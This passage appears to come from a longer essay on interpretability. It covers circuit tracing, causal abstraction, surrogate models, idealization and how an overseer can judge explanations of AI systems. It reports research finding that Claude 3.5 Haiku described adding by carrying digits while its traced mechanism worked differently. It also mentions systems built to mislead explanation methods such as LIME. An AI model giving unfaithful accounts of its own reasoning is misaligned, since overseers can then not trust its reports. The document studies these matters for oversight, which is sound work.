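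*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, shows why the researchers could not rely on the substitute alone. In a smaller model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases. For each prompt they study, the researchers add corrections that make the outputs match exactly. These corrections guarantee only behavioural faithfulness, and only on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point. The approximation may go wrong as soon as one moves away from that point, as an intervention does.

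Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, regard the Dallas experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation. Their one reservation is that the features belong to the substitute. But the answer "Sacramento" came from Haiku itself, and the substitute's predictions would probably have failed if it had misrepresented Haiku. They conclude that the experiment reduces the dependence on the substitute without removing it, which seems right.

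The method is also far from routine. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and say even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. The method takes as given how Haiku moves information from one word to another, without explaining why. Šekrst and Geld add that each graph takes a great deal of human effort, which nobody could supply for a model that people use billions of times a day.

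### Mapping an algorithm onto a network

Replacing Texas with California is an informal use of an idea called causal abstraction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe it as a way of matching a network to a simpler algorithm. The analyst needs a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. If *h* is a state of the network, *F* the network's next step, *f* the algorithm's next step and τ the map, then the following must hold:

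τ(*F*(*h*)) = *f*(τ(*h*))

Running the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. This must hold for states the analyst has altered as well as those that arise naturally. Otherwise, the algorithm might match the network's results without describing how the network calculates them.

Suppose a network has learned the lender's rule perfectly, and an analyst finds a group of units that seems to carry an intermediate result. One hypothesis is that the units hold the deduction, and another is that they hold the required income. To test these hypotheses, the analyst runs the network on one applicant, replaces the units' values with those from a run on a second applicant, and lets the calculation continue. Each hypothesis predicts what the network will then decide.

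| Run on | Units copied from | If they hold the deduction | If they hold the required income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Anna | 40 − 24 − 20 = −4, refused | 40 is below 44, refused |
| Anna | Ben | 40 − 24 − 0 = 16, approved | 40 is above 24, approved |
| Carla | Dan | 44 − 24 − 20 = 0, approved | 44 is below 50, refused |

Only the third swap helps distinguish the two hypotheses, because they predict the same decision for the first two. If the network still approves Carla with Dan's values in place, these units do not hold the required income, and we could not have learned that from any ordinary application. Researchers repeat such swaps many times and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction, which they call interchange intervention accuracy.

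In a real network, a variable like the deduction may be spread over many units, each of which also carries other information. The analyst therefore transforms the layer's numbers into new coordinates, swaps some of them, and transforms the result back. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains the transformation until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. This is efficient, but it fits the transformation to the result the analyst hoped to find.

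### Several accounts can pass the same tests

These tests can rule out an explanation, but often more than one passes. *Evaluating Explanations*, a second paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), describes a case that other researchers had noticed. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same small model and published explanations that appeared valid but described mechanisms inconsistent with each other.

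*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) investigated how common this is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. A network can build XOR from simpler operations in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The researchers asked whether the usual tests would show which method the network used, and where.

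One study tested both of the field's main strategies. The first is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour by itself, and then interpret the circuit's units. The study found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, and each had on average about 536 interpretations consistent with its units' activity. The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for a part of the network that matches it when activations are swapped between inputs. The study tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

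The problem grew with the size of the network. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several operations at once reduced the number, though only up to about four operations. A larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

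All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger ones may behave differently. But as they say, someone would have to show why the problem should disappear in larger networks, and the results so far suggest the opposite.

### When any algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues prove a more general result about causal abstraction. If the analyst may use any transformation, however complicated, any algorithm that solves a task is a perfect fit for any network that solves it. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are roughly true of many real networks, although some can fail.

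The reason is roughly that a sufficiently complicated transformation can recover the input from any layer that still contains enough information to identify it. The transformation can then compute what the algorithm would output after the swap and write in whatever numbers make the network output that answer. In that case the transformation carries out the algorithm and the network contributes very little. Without a limit on the transformation, the test for explanatory faithfulness is hardly stricter than a test for behavioural faithfulness.

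Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct next word is "Juana". The candidate algorithm chooses a name by checking the order in which the names appear. Only the larger models learned the task. Yet with a flexible transformation, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size before training, when their weights were random. A perfect score in such a test is therefore not evidence of how a model works, because the untrained models could not do the task at all.

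The choice of transformation can also change what researchers conclude about a trained network. In a small network that compared two pairs of inputs, the algorithm's variables seemed easier to find in the early layers than in the last when researchers used simple transformations. With flexible transformations, this difference disappeared. One candidate algorithm, however, matched only about half the time under every transformation tried. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their transformation was too small to find the match.

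Kitcher and Salmon raise a similar objection to van Fraassen, that any truth can explain any other unless the relevance relation is restricted. Here, an unrestricted transformation lets any algorithm that gets the outputs right explain any network that does. Both the relation and the transformation therefore need to be restricted, and the restriction has to be justified by something other than the fact that it gives the desired answer.

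The Dallas experiment is less exposed to this difficulty. Lindsey and colleagues trained their features to reproduce the network's activity with few features active, not to make the California features produce the answer "Sacramento". They labelled and grouped the features before measuring what the interventions did. But they chose which cases to publish, so the successes do not show how often such predictions come true.

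### Remedies and their costs

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear transformations, which in effect rotate the layer's coordinates. In the experiment with the names, linear transformations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. This restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, but researchers have found concepts that networks apparently do not store that way. Linear transformations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may add something that the model lacks.

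Another option is to test the translation on unfamiliar material. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible transformation on one set of names, and it failed on another. This check is useful and takes little effort, so leaving it out seems hard to justify. But it only catches translations that have memorised their examples, so if two incompatible accounts both work on new inputs, it can't show which is correct.

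Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation did not single out one in their networks, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account. Researchers could also weigh the complexity of the translation against its accuracy, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues point out that an earlier debate about probes, small models that read information off a network's internal states, never settled the same question.

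In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose judging explanations by a longer list of virtues taken from the philosophy of science, including being hard to vary. They score an explanation by its accuracy (the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the observed data) minus its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. This penalises explanations patched to fit awkward data. But two very different explanations may both qualify, because each is compared only with small edits of itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently.

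Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter form of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for all the network's states and researchers must give a causal justification for anything they leave out. This would presumably eliminate many of the rival circuits, but it would also make explanations longer and harder to produce.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating in advance what the evidence could distinguish. For instance, if the topic and sentiment of a text always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can tell which of them a feature represents. Telling them apart requires texts in which one changes without the other. Under suitable assumptions about such variation, one can prove that a method will recover the right variables, up to their order and scale. The proof applies only if the assumptions hold, which is difficult to check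 for a large model.

Researchers can also compare two models without choosing an explanation for either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share the same interpretation, and demonstrates it on toy models and pre-trained language models. An overseer might use this estimate to judge whether an explanation of one model is likely to carry over to another, but not whether the explanation is correct.

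### Does it have to be the true account?

If several accounts pass every available test, does it matter which is true? An account could aim for either of two standards. Ontological faithfulness requires it to describe parts and steps that exist in the network. Instrumental adequacy requires only that it help people predict and control what the network does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for the first. They hold that each trained network contains a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, and they adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. In the original version, the success of science would be a miracle if our best theories were not at least approximately true. Similarly, they argue, it would be a miracle if an account correctly predicted a network's states at every layer and held up under interventions, but did not match the real mechanism.

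The XOR results weaken this argument considerably. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of accounts that passed, most of them incompatible with each other. If only one can be true, nearly all of them must be false. The argument may be stronger for a large network, where an account has to make many more predictions, but there is little evidence for this yet.

Méloux and colleagues are open to the second standard, and describe a dispute involving it. Makelov and colleagues had warned that the swaps used in distributed alignment search can activate pathways the network does not normally use, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanation still allowed people to predict and manipulate the network. Both sides could be right, since they were judging the explanation by different standards.

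Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without deciding which is the real mechanism, and Williams and colleagues think the best way to divide a network into parts likewise depends on the researcher's purpose. This explains why a coarse account and a detailed one can both be correct, but it doesn't explain the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared accounts with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification.

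Joshi and colleagues object to a purely practical standard because success in a test may not last. Edits to a model's stored facts can stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that work well on one dataset can fail on another. This may be acceptable for exploratory work, but when safety depends on the result, people need to know why a method works in order to know when it will fail.

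How much the mechanism matters depends on the question. The two loan programs make the same decision about every applicant, so whichever one the lender runs, Anna's postcode explains why it refused her and not Ben. She doesn't need to know whether the program calculates a deduction or a required income. An engineer who wants to edit the program does, because the same edit would have different effects in the two programs. Anyone who uses an account of a real network to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations also needs to know the mechanism, because rival accounts may give the same predictions only for inputs that somebody has tested.

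### Claiming no more than the test shows

Even a well-designed test supports only some of the claims people make about its result. Joshi and colleagues sort claims into three levels, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level concerns association, or whether two things occur together. The next concerns intervention, or whether changing one thing changes another, usually on average over many cases. The highest concerns counterfactuals, or whether the outcome in this particular case would have been different had something else been different. Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at a higher one.

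In the Dallas experiment, the active "Texas" features show only that someone can read "Texas" off Haiku's internal state. Haiku might not have used it. Replacing Texas with California shows that these features can control the answer to this prompt. It does not show that they are the only route to "Austin", let alone that Haiku answers all questions about capitals this way. Joshi and colleagues stress that a component can be sufficient to change an output without the output depending on it. They endorse testing both, by inserting the component's activity where it was missing and removing it where it was present. Lindsey and colleagues did something close to this by suppressing features as well as swapping them.

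Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic about neural networks in considering counterfactual claims about single cases largely unverifiable. An analyst can run the same prompt again, change one internal state and see what happens, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The meaning of the result remains uncertain, because features labelled "Texas" may also carry other information, and altering them may push the network into a condition it never reaches by itself.

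Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often researchers overstate their results. They compared what each method could establish with what the wording suggested, and found that roughly half the claims could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Typically, a paper called something "the" circuit for a behaviour after showing only that it was one such circuit, or said that a model "encodes" a concept after showing only that a probe could detect it. This pilot study classified claims largely by their verbs, which researchers may use out of habit, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings. Still, readers who have only the wording can't tell which reading the researchers intended.

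## Judging whether a simplification is legitimate

Even an explanation that passes every available test leaves out most of what a network calculated. It may also misdescribe what it keeps, as a surrogate model does when it approximates a complicated function with a straight line. Scientists routinely simplify in both ways, usually without harm. But some simplifications mislead people about what they asked, and an overseer needs a way to recognise them.

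### Must an explanation of an opaque model be wrong?

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". The claim was about surrogate models, which cannot match the original everywhere. In Rudin's example, a surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, so one explanation in ten is wrong. A user who can't tell which ones are wrong has no reason to trust any particular explanation, or the model behind it.

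A surrogate can closely match a model's outputs and still rely on different information. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear surrogate for it that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS might not use race at all. Race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate can predict the tool's outputs partly from race even if the tool never receives a defendant's race. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

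An explanation can also be accurate but omit too much. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog, one highlighting the regions that count as evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so no one could use them to work out why the network chose one label over the other.

Rudin proposes using models simple enough to read whenever the stakes are high. COMPAS is no more accurate than three rules about age and past crimes, which suggests that readable models need not be less accurate. Rudin would forbid an opaque model for a high-stakes decision unless its operator could prove that no readable model is about as accurate. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out, that rule would probably keep opaque models out of nearly all such decisions. This may well be the best policy for loans, but nobody has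 a readable substitute for a language model, so people will still need simplified accounts of opaque systems.

In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher defended simplified explanations of AI decisions by comparing them to the idealized models of science, which misrepresent things on purpose and still help people understand them. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, says this defence rests on three similarities. A method such as LIME simplifies, flags the features that made a difference, and focuses on one of the many causal patterns in the network. Sullivan agrees that an explanation shouldn't be rejected just because it contains falsehoods, but notes that Fleisher's argument is about what these methods aim to do and doesn't show whether particular methods succeed.

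### Why the ideal gas law works

The standard example of a successful idealization is the ideal gas law, PV = NkT. Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, N the number of particles, T the temperature and k a constant. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, go through a derivation that makes the false assumption easy to find:

- Physicists first calculate a sum, Z, over all the states the gas could be in. A state with energy E contributes e^(−E/kT).
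- They then assume that the particles do not interact. The room available to each particle is in that case proportional to the volume, whatever the others are doing, so Z = V^N × f(T)^N, where f depends only on temperature.
- The pressure equals kT multiplied by the rate at which the logarithm of Z changes with volume. That rate is N/V, which gives PV = NkT.

Real particles do interact. Without the false assumption, the same theory gives a longer equation:

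PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

B accounts for interactions between pairs of particles, C for interactions between triplets, and so on. In a hot gas at low density, the volume is large, so all the terms after the 1 are close to zero and the equation reduces to the ideal gas law. In a dense gas, those terms are too large to ignore, so the ideal gas law fails and physicists use a different one.

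This answers part of Rudin's argument about the 90% surrogate. The ideal gas law is also wrong some of the time, but physicists know when, and they can check by adding the interactions between molecules back in. A user has reason to distrust every explanation only if they can't tell which ones are wrong, but this is often the case for people who are given explanations of a neural network.

The philosopher Michael Strevens turned the example into a general rule, which is to distort only what makes no difference. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) describes his view as dividing an idealized model into two parts. The first must accurately represent the factors that made a difference to the thing being explained. The second is false and indicates which factors made no difference. For example, setting the interactions between particles to zero shows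 that a physicist can ignore them.

Not every idealization has this purpose. Rohwer and Rice set out three kinds that Michael Weisberg distinguished in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007):

- Galilean idealization makes a problem easier to calculate. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall without resistance, and had to settle for the medium with the least resistance he could find. Scientists should remove such a distortion once they have better methods.
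- Minimalist idealization keeps only the factors that made a difference. The gas law and Strevens's rule belong here. Scientists have no reason to remove these distortions later, because the simpler model shows what matters better than a complete one would.
- Multiple-models idealization uses several models that contradict each other, because no single one can be precise, general and accurate at once. The US National Weather Service forecasts with three incompatible models for this reason.

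Rohwer and Rice add a fourth kind, in which a model shows only how something could happen. Biologists had wondered why animals that compete for food or mates rarely fight to the death, and many thought they held back for the good of the species. A simple game between aggressive "hawks" and cautious "doves" showed that selection among individuals could also produce this restraint. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, and it describes no real species. A model of this kind can resolve a puzzle, but it would not answer Anna, who wants to know how the lender actually reached its decision.

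### Whether the falsehood does any of the work

Strevens's rule is stricter than some philosophers think necessary. Angela Potochnik allows a model to distort factors that do make a difference, if this brings out a pattern the investigator cares about. One of her examples is a model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. Like the game of hawks and doves, it assumes an infinite population without sexual reproduction. Both assumptions remove factors that affect how a trait spreads, to make the long-term benefit of sharing visible. A postcode decided Anna's case, but by Potochnik's standard an economist studying how the lender weighs income against debt could ignore postcodes. Anna could not ignore them, because she cares about a different pattern.

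Potochnik's view and Catherine Elgin's defence of "felicitous falsehoods" both seem to give the falsehood some credit for the understanding that results.

Sullivan and Khalifa disagree. They think the false part of an idealization is merely convenient, and that any understanding comes from the parts that are at least approximately true. In the gas law, they argue, assuming that particles don't interact makes the calculation easier and draws attention to what is irrelevant, but neither is in itself a gain in knowledge. Someone who worked through the longer equation would learn the same facts with more effort. And if the extra terms in that equation had not vanished, the assumption would have made the interactions seem irrelevant when they were not. It gives the right result only because it agrees with the more accurate theory.

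Sullivan and Khalifa extend the argument to Thomas Schelling's model of segregated cities. Schelling placed two types of agent on a grid and let each one move if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own type. The grid became segregated, although none of the agents wanted that. The model ignores the cost of moving and the laws that kept Black and white residents apart in cities such as Baltimore. It still seems to identify one cause of segregation, but Sullivan and Khalifa credit later studies, which used survey data on people's actual preferences, with establishing that link. If those studies had traced all segregation to racist institutions and individual prejudice, there would be no reason to believe that the model identifies an actual cause.

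A falsehood isn't necessarily a source of knowledge just because people couldn't follow the accurate version. Sullivan and Khalifa accept that a model has to be readable before anyone can learn from it, but they distinguish understanding what a model states from understanding the thing it describes. They note that many crackpot theories are easy to read. They also imagine people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by picturing the particles as a community that has banished Einstein. The story might help those people, but that hardly makes it a source of knowledge about gases.

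Convenience matters more for a neural network than this suggests, because the accurate version is a trillion numbers that nobody can read. But if, as they argue, a simplification helps only because it conveys something true, an overseer can reasonably ask whoever offers it to state that truth and show how they know it.

With gases, showing that the simplification was legitimate meant replacing the false assumption with a more accurate one, step by step, in a well-established theory. Luo and Chua (2026) argue that philosophers have made this requirement unrealistically strict. They use examples from physics to describe looser ways of checking an idealization, which include checks within a single model, comparisons between models, and measurement. An overseer of an AI system also needs a looser way, because a network comes with no series of ever smaller corrections. The overseer can instead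 put an omitted factor back and run the system again.

### Sullivan's four phases

Sullivan begins with a case in which an idealization went wrong. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, but it let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the assumption. The 5-kilometre limit affected how much pollution the model attributed to each source, which was what people wanted to know. The gas law also contains a false assumption, but that assumption has almost no effect on the quantities the law relates.

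Sullivan's framework applies this kind of reasoning to explanations of AI systems, in four phases.

Whether a simplification is legitimate depends first on the explanation's purpose, which may be to help someone understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. Even a purpose that sounds simple can be ambiguous. LIME was designed to establish trust, but patients often trust a doctor's diagnosis without understanding it, while in other settings people trust a decision only after they understand the reasoning. A distortion that is harmless for one kind of trust may destroy the other.

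The second phase concerns the idealization practice, which covers how the method distorts the system and why that distortion should be acceptable. Sullivan assumes for the sake of argument that explanation methods use minimalist idealization, which is reasonable because most of them are presented as picking out the features that made the difference. A developer who prefers another practice must justify it and cannot declare a new kind of idealization whenever a method fails.

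In the third phase, the overseer identifies the ideals of the practice and turns them into rules for testing whether a given explanation meets them. For minimalist idealization, the ideals are simplicity and the isolation of difference-makers.

The last thing to judge is how the explanation is presented to the user. Unlike physicists using the ideal gas law, loan applicants usually don't know where the explanation they are given idealizes. An explanation can therefore pass all the technical tests and still fail at this step, for instance by presenting an unfair system as fair, which is called fairwashing. Sullivan suggests running studies that ask users what they think an explanation is for and what its limits are.

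A simplification succeeds only if it meets the standard of each phase and the phases fit together. Even an accurate method fails if it was designed for one purpose but is presented to users as serving another.

### Three tests on a loan surrogate

For the third phase Sullivan proposes three possible rules. They are easiest to see at work on the invented lender, whose rule is simple enough to check every answer. Let the gap be an applicant's income minus twice their debt. The lender approves anyone whose gap is at least 0, after deducting 20 if the postcode is flagged and the debt is above 10. Now suppose that someone explains these decisions with a surrogate that never mentions postcodes:

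Approve if income − 2 × debt is at least 20.

The deduction is never more than 20, so the lender always refuses applicants with a gap below 0 and always approves those with a gap of 20 or more. In between, the decision depends on whether the deduction applies. Suppose 100 people apply.

| Applicants | Number | Lender | Surrogate | Lender, with any flag cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap below 0, or 20 and more | 90 | refusal below 0, approval from 20 | same as lender | no change |
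| Gap from 0 to under 20, flagged postcode and debt above 10 | 5 | refusal | refusal | approval |
| Gap from 0 to under 20, without both conditions | 5 | approval | refusal | approval |

Sullivan's first rule, "map", requires the surrogate e to give the same output as the opaque system b for every possible input (e(x) = b(x) for all x). The loan surrogate fails because it agrees with the lender on only 95 of 100 applicants, though many people would still consider that a good result.

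The second rule, "elimination", comes from Strevens. An explanation passes if the system makes the same decision without the input features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. Formally, b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of these features, where X is the full set of input features. Unlike "map", this rule applies to one decision at a time, so an explanation may pass for one applicant and fail for another.

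The surrogate treats the postcode as irrelevant, so the test is to clear the postcode flag. Dan's score is then −10, and the lender still refuses him. Anna's score is 16, and the lender approves her. An explanation of Dan's refusal can therefore legitimately leave out the postcode, but an explanation of Anna's cannot, even though the surrogate gives the correct decision for both. The surrogate also gives the correct decision for the other four applicants in Anna's group, but the wrong reason for it.

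Ben's case shows why the elimination rule isn't enough. He has no flag to clear, so removing it changes nothing and the surrogate passes. But his gap is 16, so the surrogate refuses him, although the lender approved him. Sullivan suggests that an explanation may have to satisfy both the map rule and the elimination rule. Here the surrogate fails the map rule for five applicants and the elimination rule for five others, so it passes both for only 90 of the 100.

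The third rule, "prob", relaxes either of the others by requiring only that it hold with a probability above some threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the loan surrogate passes the relaxed versions of both map and elimination, since each holds for 95 applicants. This might satisfy an engineer looking for errors in the system as a whole. But Anna wants the actual reason for her refusal, not the most common one, so a rule that allows five failures in a hundred is no use to her if she is one of the five. Sullivan makes the same point about users in general.

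### Good reasons and good advice

The surrogate fails to explain Anna's refusal, but it happens to give her correct advice. It implies that she needs an income of 44 or a debt of 10, and the lender would approve her with either. Dan's low gap legitimately explains his refusal, but the surrogate wrongly implies that, with an income of only 20, he would have to pay off his entire debt. Reducing it to 10 would be enough, because the deduction would no longer apply and his score would be 20 − 20 = 0.

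So the same simplification is good for advice and bad for understanding in one case, and the reverse in the other. This supports Sullivan's decision to begin with the purpose of an explanation. It also means an overseer can't approve a surrogate once and for all, even for a single lender.

Sullivan and Khalifa hold that only the true parts of an idealization provide understanding. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, objects that models often cannot be divided into accurate and inaccurate parts. The number 20 in the surrogate seems to be an example. It combines the lender's threshold of 0 with the deduction in a way that is right for people who receive the deduction and wrong for everyone else, so that part of the surrogate is neither simply true nor simply false. But a particular claim derived from it, such as the claim that Anna would succeed with an income of 44, can still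 be true or false. Sullivan and Khalifa's position still seems tenable if they apply it to such claims rather than to parts of the model.

### What elimination cannot show

Elimination is the most informative of the three tests, but it has several gaps. One is that "removing" a feature can mean different things. A postcode has to have some value, and clearing the flag is only one choice. If removing Ben's postcode meant giving him a flagged one, he would be in Anna's position and the lender would refuse him. In a photograph, an analyst might replace a region with grey, blur or a piece of another picture, and the network may respond differently to each. Anyone who reports such a result should therefore state what replaced the feature.

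Sullivan's formula also checks only the features that a surrogate leaves out. A surrogate for COMPAS that used age, criminal history and race could pass even if COMPAS never received anyone's race, because it would leave out nothing that mattered. Strevens's own procedure would exclude race, since it removes factors until only the necessary ones remain.

Two features can also each be enough to produce the same decision. The diagnostic system that flags an infection for either a fever or a high white cell count will still flag a patient who has both if one is removed. An explanation that mentions only the fever therefore passes, and so does one that mentions only the cell count. An explanation that treats both as irrelevant fails, because the rule requires that every combination of supposedly irrelevant features can be removed together without changing the decision.

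Finally, elimination changes only the system's inputs, so it could not distinguish the two loan programs that reach the same decisions by different steps.

### Feature scores and counterfactual explanations

Sullivan applies the framework to the two most common families of methods and finds that both probably fail as minimalist idealizations.

LIME and SHAP, the leading methods for feature scores, do not satisfy the map condition. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, even the best method reached only nearly 85% agreement with the opaque model, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan doubts that even 80% is high enough to establish what caused a decision. The evidence on elimination is indirect, because Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested it. Other researchers had built systems for which LIME and SHAP failed to show the most important feature, and had found that small changes in the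 input could alter the scores a great deal. A method that reliably identified the difference-makers should not fail so easily.

The charge of rule failure is stronger for map than for elimination, but map may be an unfair test of LIME, which tries to imitate a model only near a single case. Sullivan acknowledges that this is unusual. Scientific idealizations normally leave out local details to reveal a general pattern, whereas LIME distorts the general pattern to describe the area around one case. Sullivan suggests that this might be a new kind of idealization, if someone can justify it. As for elimination, a deliberately deceptive system shows that a method can fail, but not how often it fails with ordinary systems. An overseer could find out by running the test on a sample of real decisions, which would take very little effort for most models.

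Counterfactual explanations describe a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as "with a debt of 10, you would have been approved." Their supporters point out that these statements cannot be false, because they come from running the model. Sullivan replies that the methods still idealize, because they have to select a few of the many changes that would work. An explanation that mentions only an applicant's debt, for instance, treats her postcode as unimportant.

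Sullivan mainly objects that researchers use these explanations for conflicting purposes. Someone who wants to understand a decision needs to know the difference-makers in the model, including those nobody can change, while someone who wants advice needs possible changes that work in the world as well as in the model. Suppose Anna reduces her debt to 10 by selling the van she works with, and her income falls to 18. Her score is then 18 − 20 = −2, and the lender refuses her again. The original statement was correct, but it applied only if her income stayed the same.

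To avoid this, an advice method needs a causal model of how an applicant's circumstances affect each other. Such models are hard to obtain, and Sullivan reports that most research does not attempt one. One exception, which Sullivan considers a possible success, uses probabilities to allow for incomplete causal knowledge. Many researchers also test whether their advice helps users understand the AI model better, when they should test whether users can follow the advice. Sullivan accepts advice that leaves out the main reason for a decision, provided the user knows it is advice and not an explanation. A letter telling Anna how to qualify next time would therefore be legitimate if she knew it was advice, but not if it were headed "Why we refused you".

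### Using several simplifications together

All these verdicts depend on treating the methods as minimalist idealization. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, argues that simple surrogates cannot be minimalist models. A minimalist model has to contain the true difference-makers, and only one set of these is correct in a given context. But researchers who build rule lists or small decision trees often find many that are equally accurate and use different features. Páez argues that surrogates are not Galilean idealizations either. Nobody plans to remove their distortions later, because a surrogate without distortions would be the model it was meant to explain. Páez therefore argues that their value lies in their practical use.

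Páez is right that accuracy doesn't settle the choice between surrogates. The earlier surrogate, which approves anyone with a gap of at least 0, agrees with the lender on 95 of the 100 applicants, as does the surrogate with a threshold of 20. Yet the first would approve Anna and the second would refuse her. Páez goes too far in concluding from such cases that there is no known truth that a surrogate has to match, because clearing Anna's flag shows that both surrogates leave out something that mattered in her case. When two accounts are equally accurate, an intervention can sometimes show which is better, although the XOR networks showed that several accounts may still fit even after many interventions.

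Sullivan sees the variety of surrogates as a possible remedy. If one method cannot satisfy the rules of minimalist idealization, an overseer might use several as multiple-models idealization, as the Weather Service does with its forecasts. The two loan surrogates, for example, agree with each other and with the lender about 90 applicants. They disagree about the ten whose gap is from 0 to under 20, which are the cases that income and debt do not settle. An auditor who did not know about the postcode rule would learn from this disagreement where to look for a missing factor.

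Using several methods also makes manipulation harder. Researchers found that a system designed to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, although systems designed to mislead SHAP did affect LIME. But agreement is weaker evidence when the methods miss the same things. If the lender subtracted 40 for a rare condition that neither surrogate included, the surrogates could agree about an applicant and both be wrong.

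Sullivan also points out that there is no accepted rule for deciding how to weigh the methods when they conflict. Receiving several explanations at once can confuse people, so Sullivan thinks the approach may suit engineers auditing a model more than it suits the public. An auditor can make good use of two surrogates that disagree about Anna, but Anna needs to know what the investigation found, which is that her income and debt would have been good enough if the lender had not flagged her postcode.

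## Explaining a mechanism that matches no human method

It is easiest to judge whether a simplification leaves out anything important when the system works in a way people recognise. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case where it does not, although the task is one that most people learned at school. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, and it answered 95. The features behind the answer formed two parallel routes:

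- One route estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- The other route fixes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for "the sum ends in 5", much as a person remembers an addition table.

Haiku then combines the two results. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. The estimate here is 92, and the closest number ending in 5 is 95.

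The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced how Haiku produced the 95 in that conversation, and found the same two routes. Lindsey and colleagues think the account and the mechanism differ because Haiku learned them separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but its method of adding is whatever calculation training happened to produce.

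### What the schoolbook account does explain

The schoolbook account correctly explains why 95 is the right answer, but that is a fact about numbers and would hold even if Haiku had guessed. The same account is false as an explanation of how Haiku got 95, because it includes a step the researchers did not find.

Even then, part of the account can be correct, depending on which alternative answer the question asks about. If someone asks why Haiku answered 95 rather than 94, "because 6 + 9 ends in 5" is true of both the schoolbook method and the model. If they ask why it answered 95 rather than 85, the schoolbook answer is that it carried the 1, but the traced features suggest that it estimated a sum near 92.

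A pupil learning addition needs only an explanation of how to add, but an engineer who wants to predict Haiku's mistakes needs to know how the model adds. If the correct sum is 95, someone who forgets to carry gets 85, but a poor estimate could just as easily produce 105. The schoolbook explanation is particularly misleading for the engineer because its arithmetic is correct.

### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

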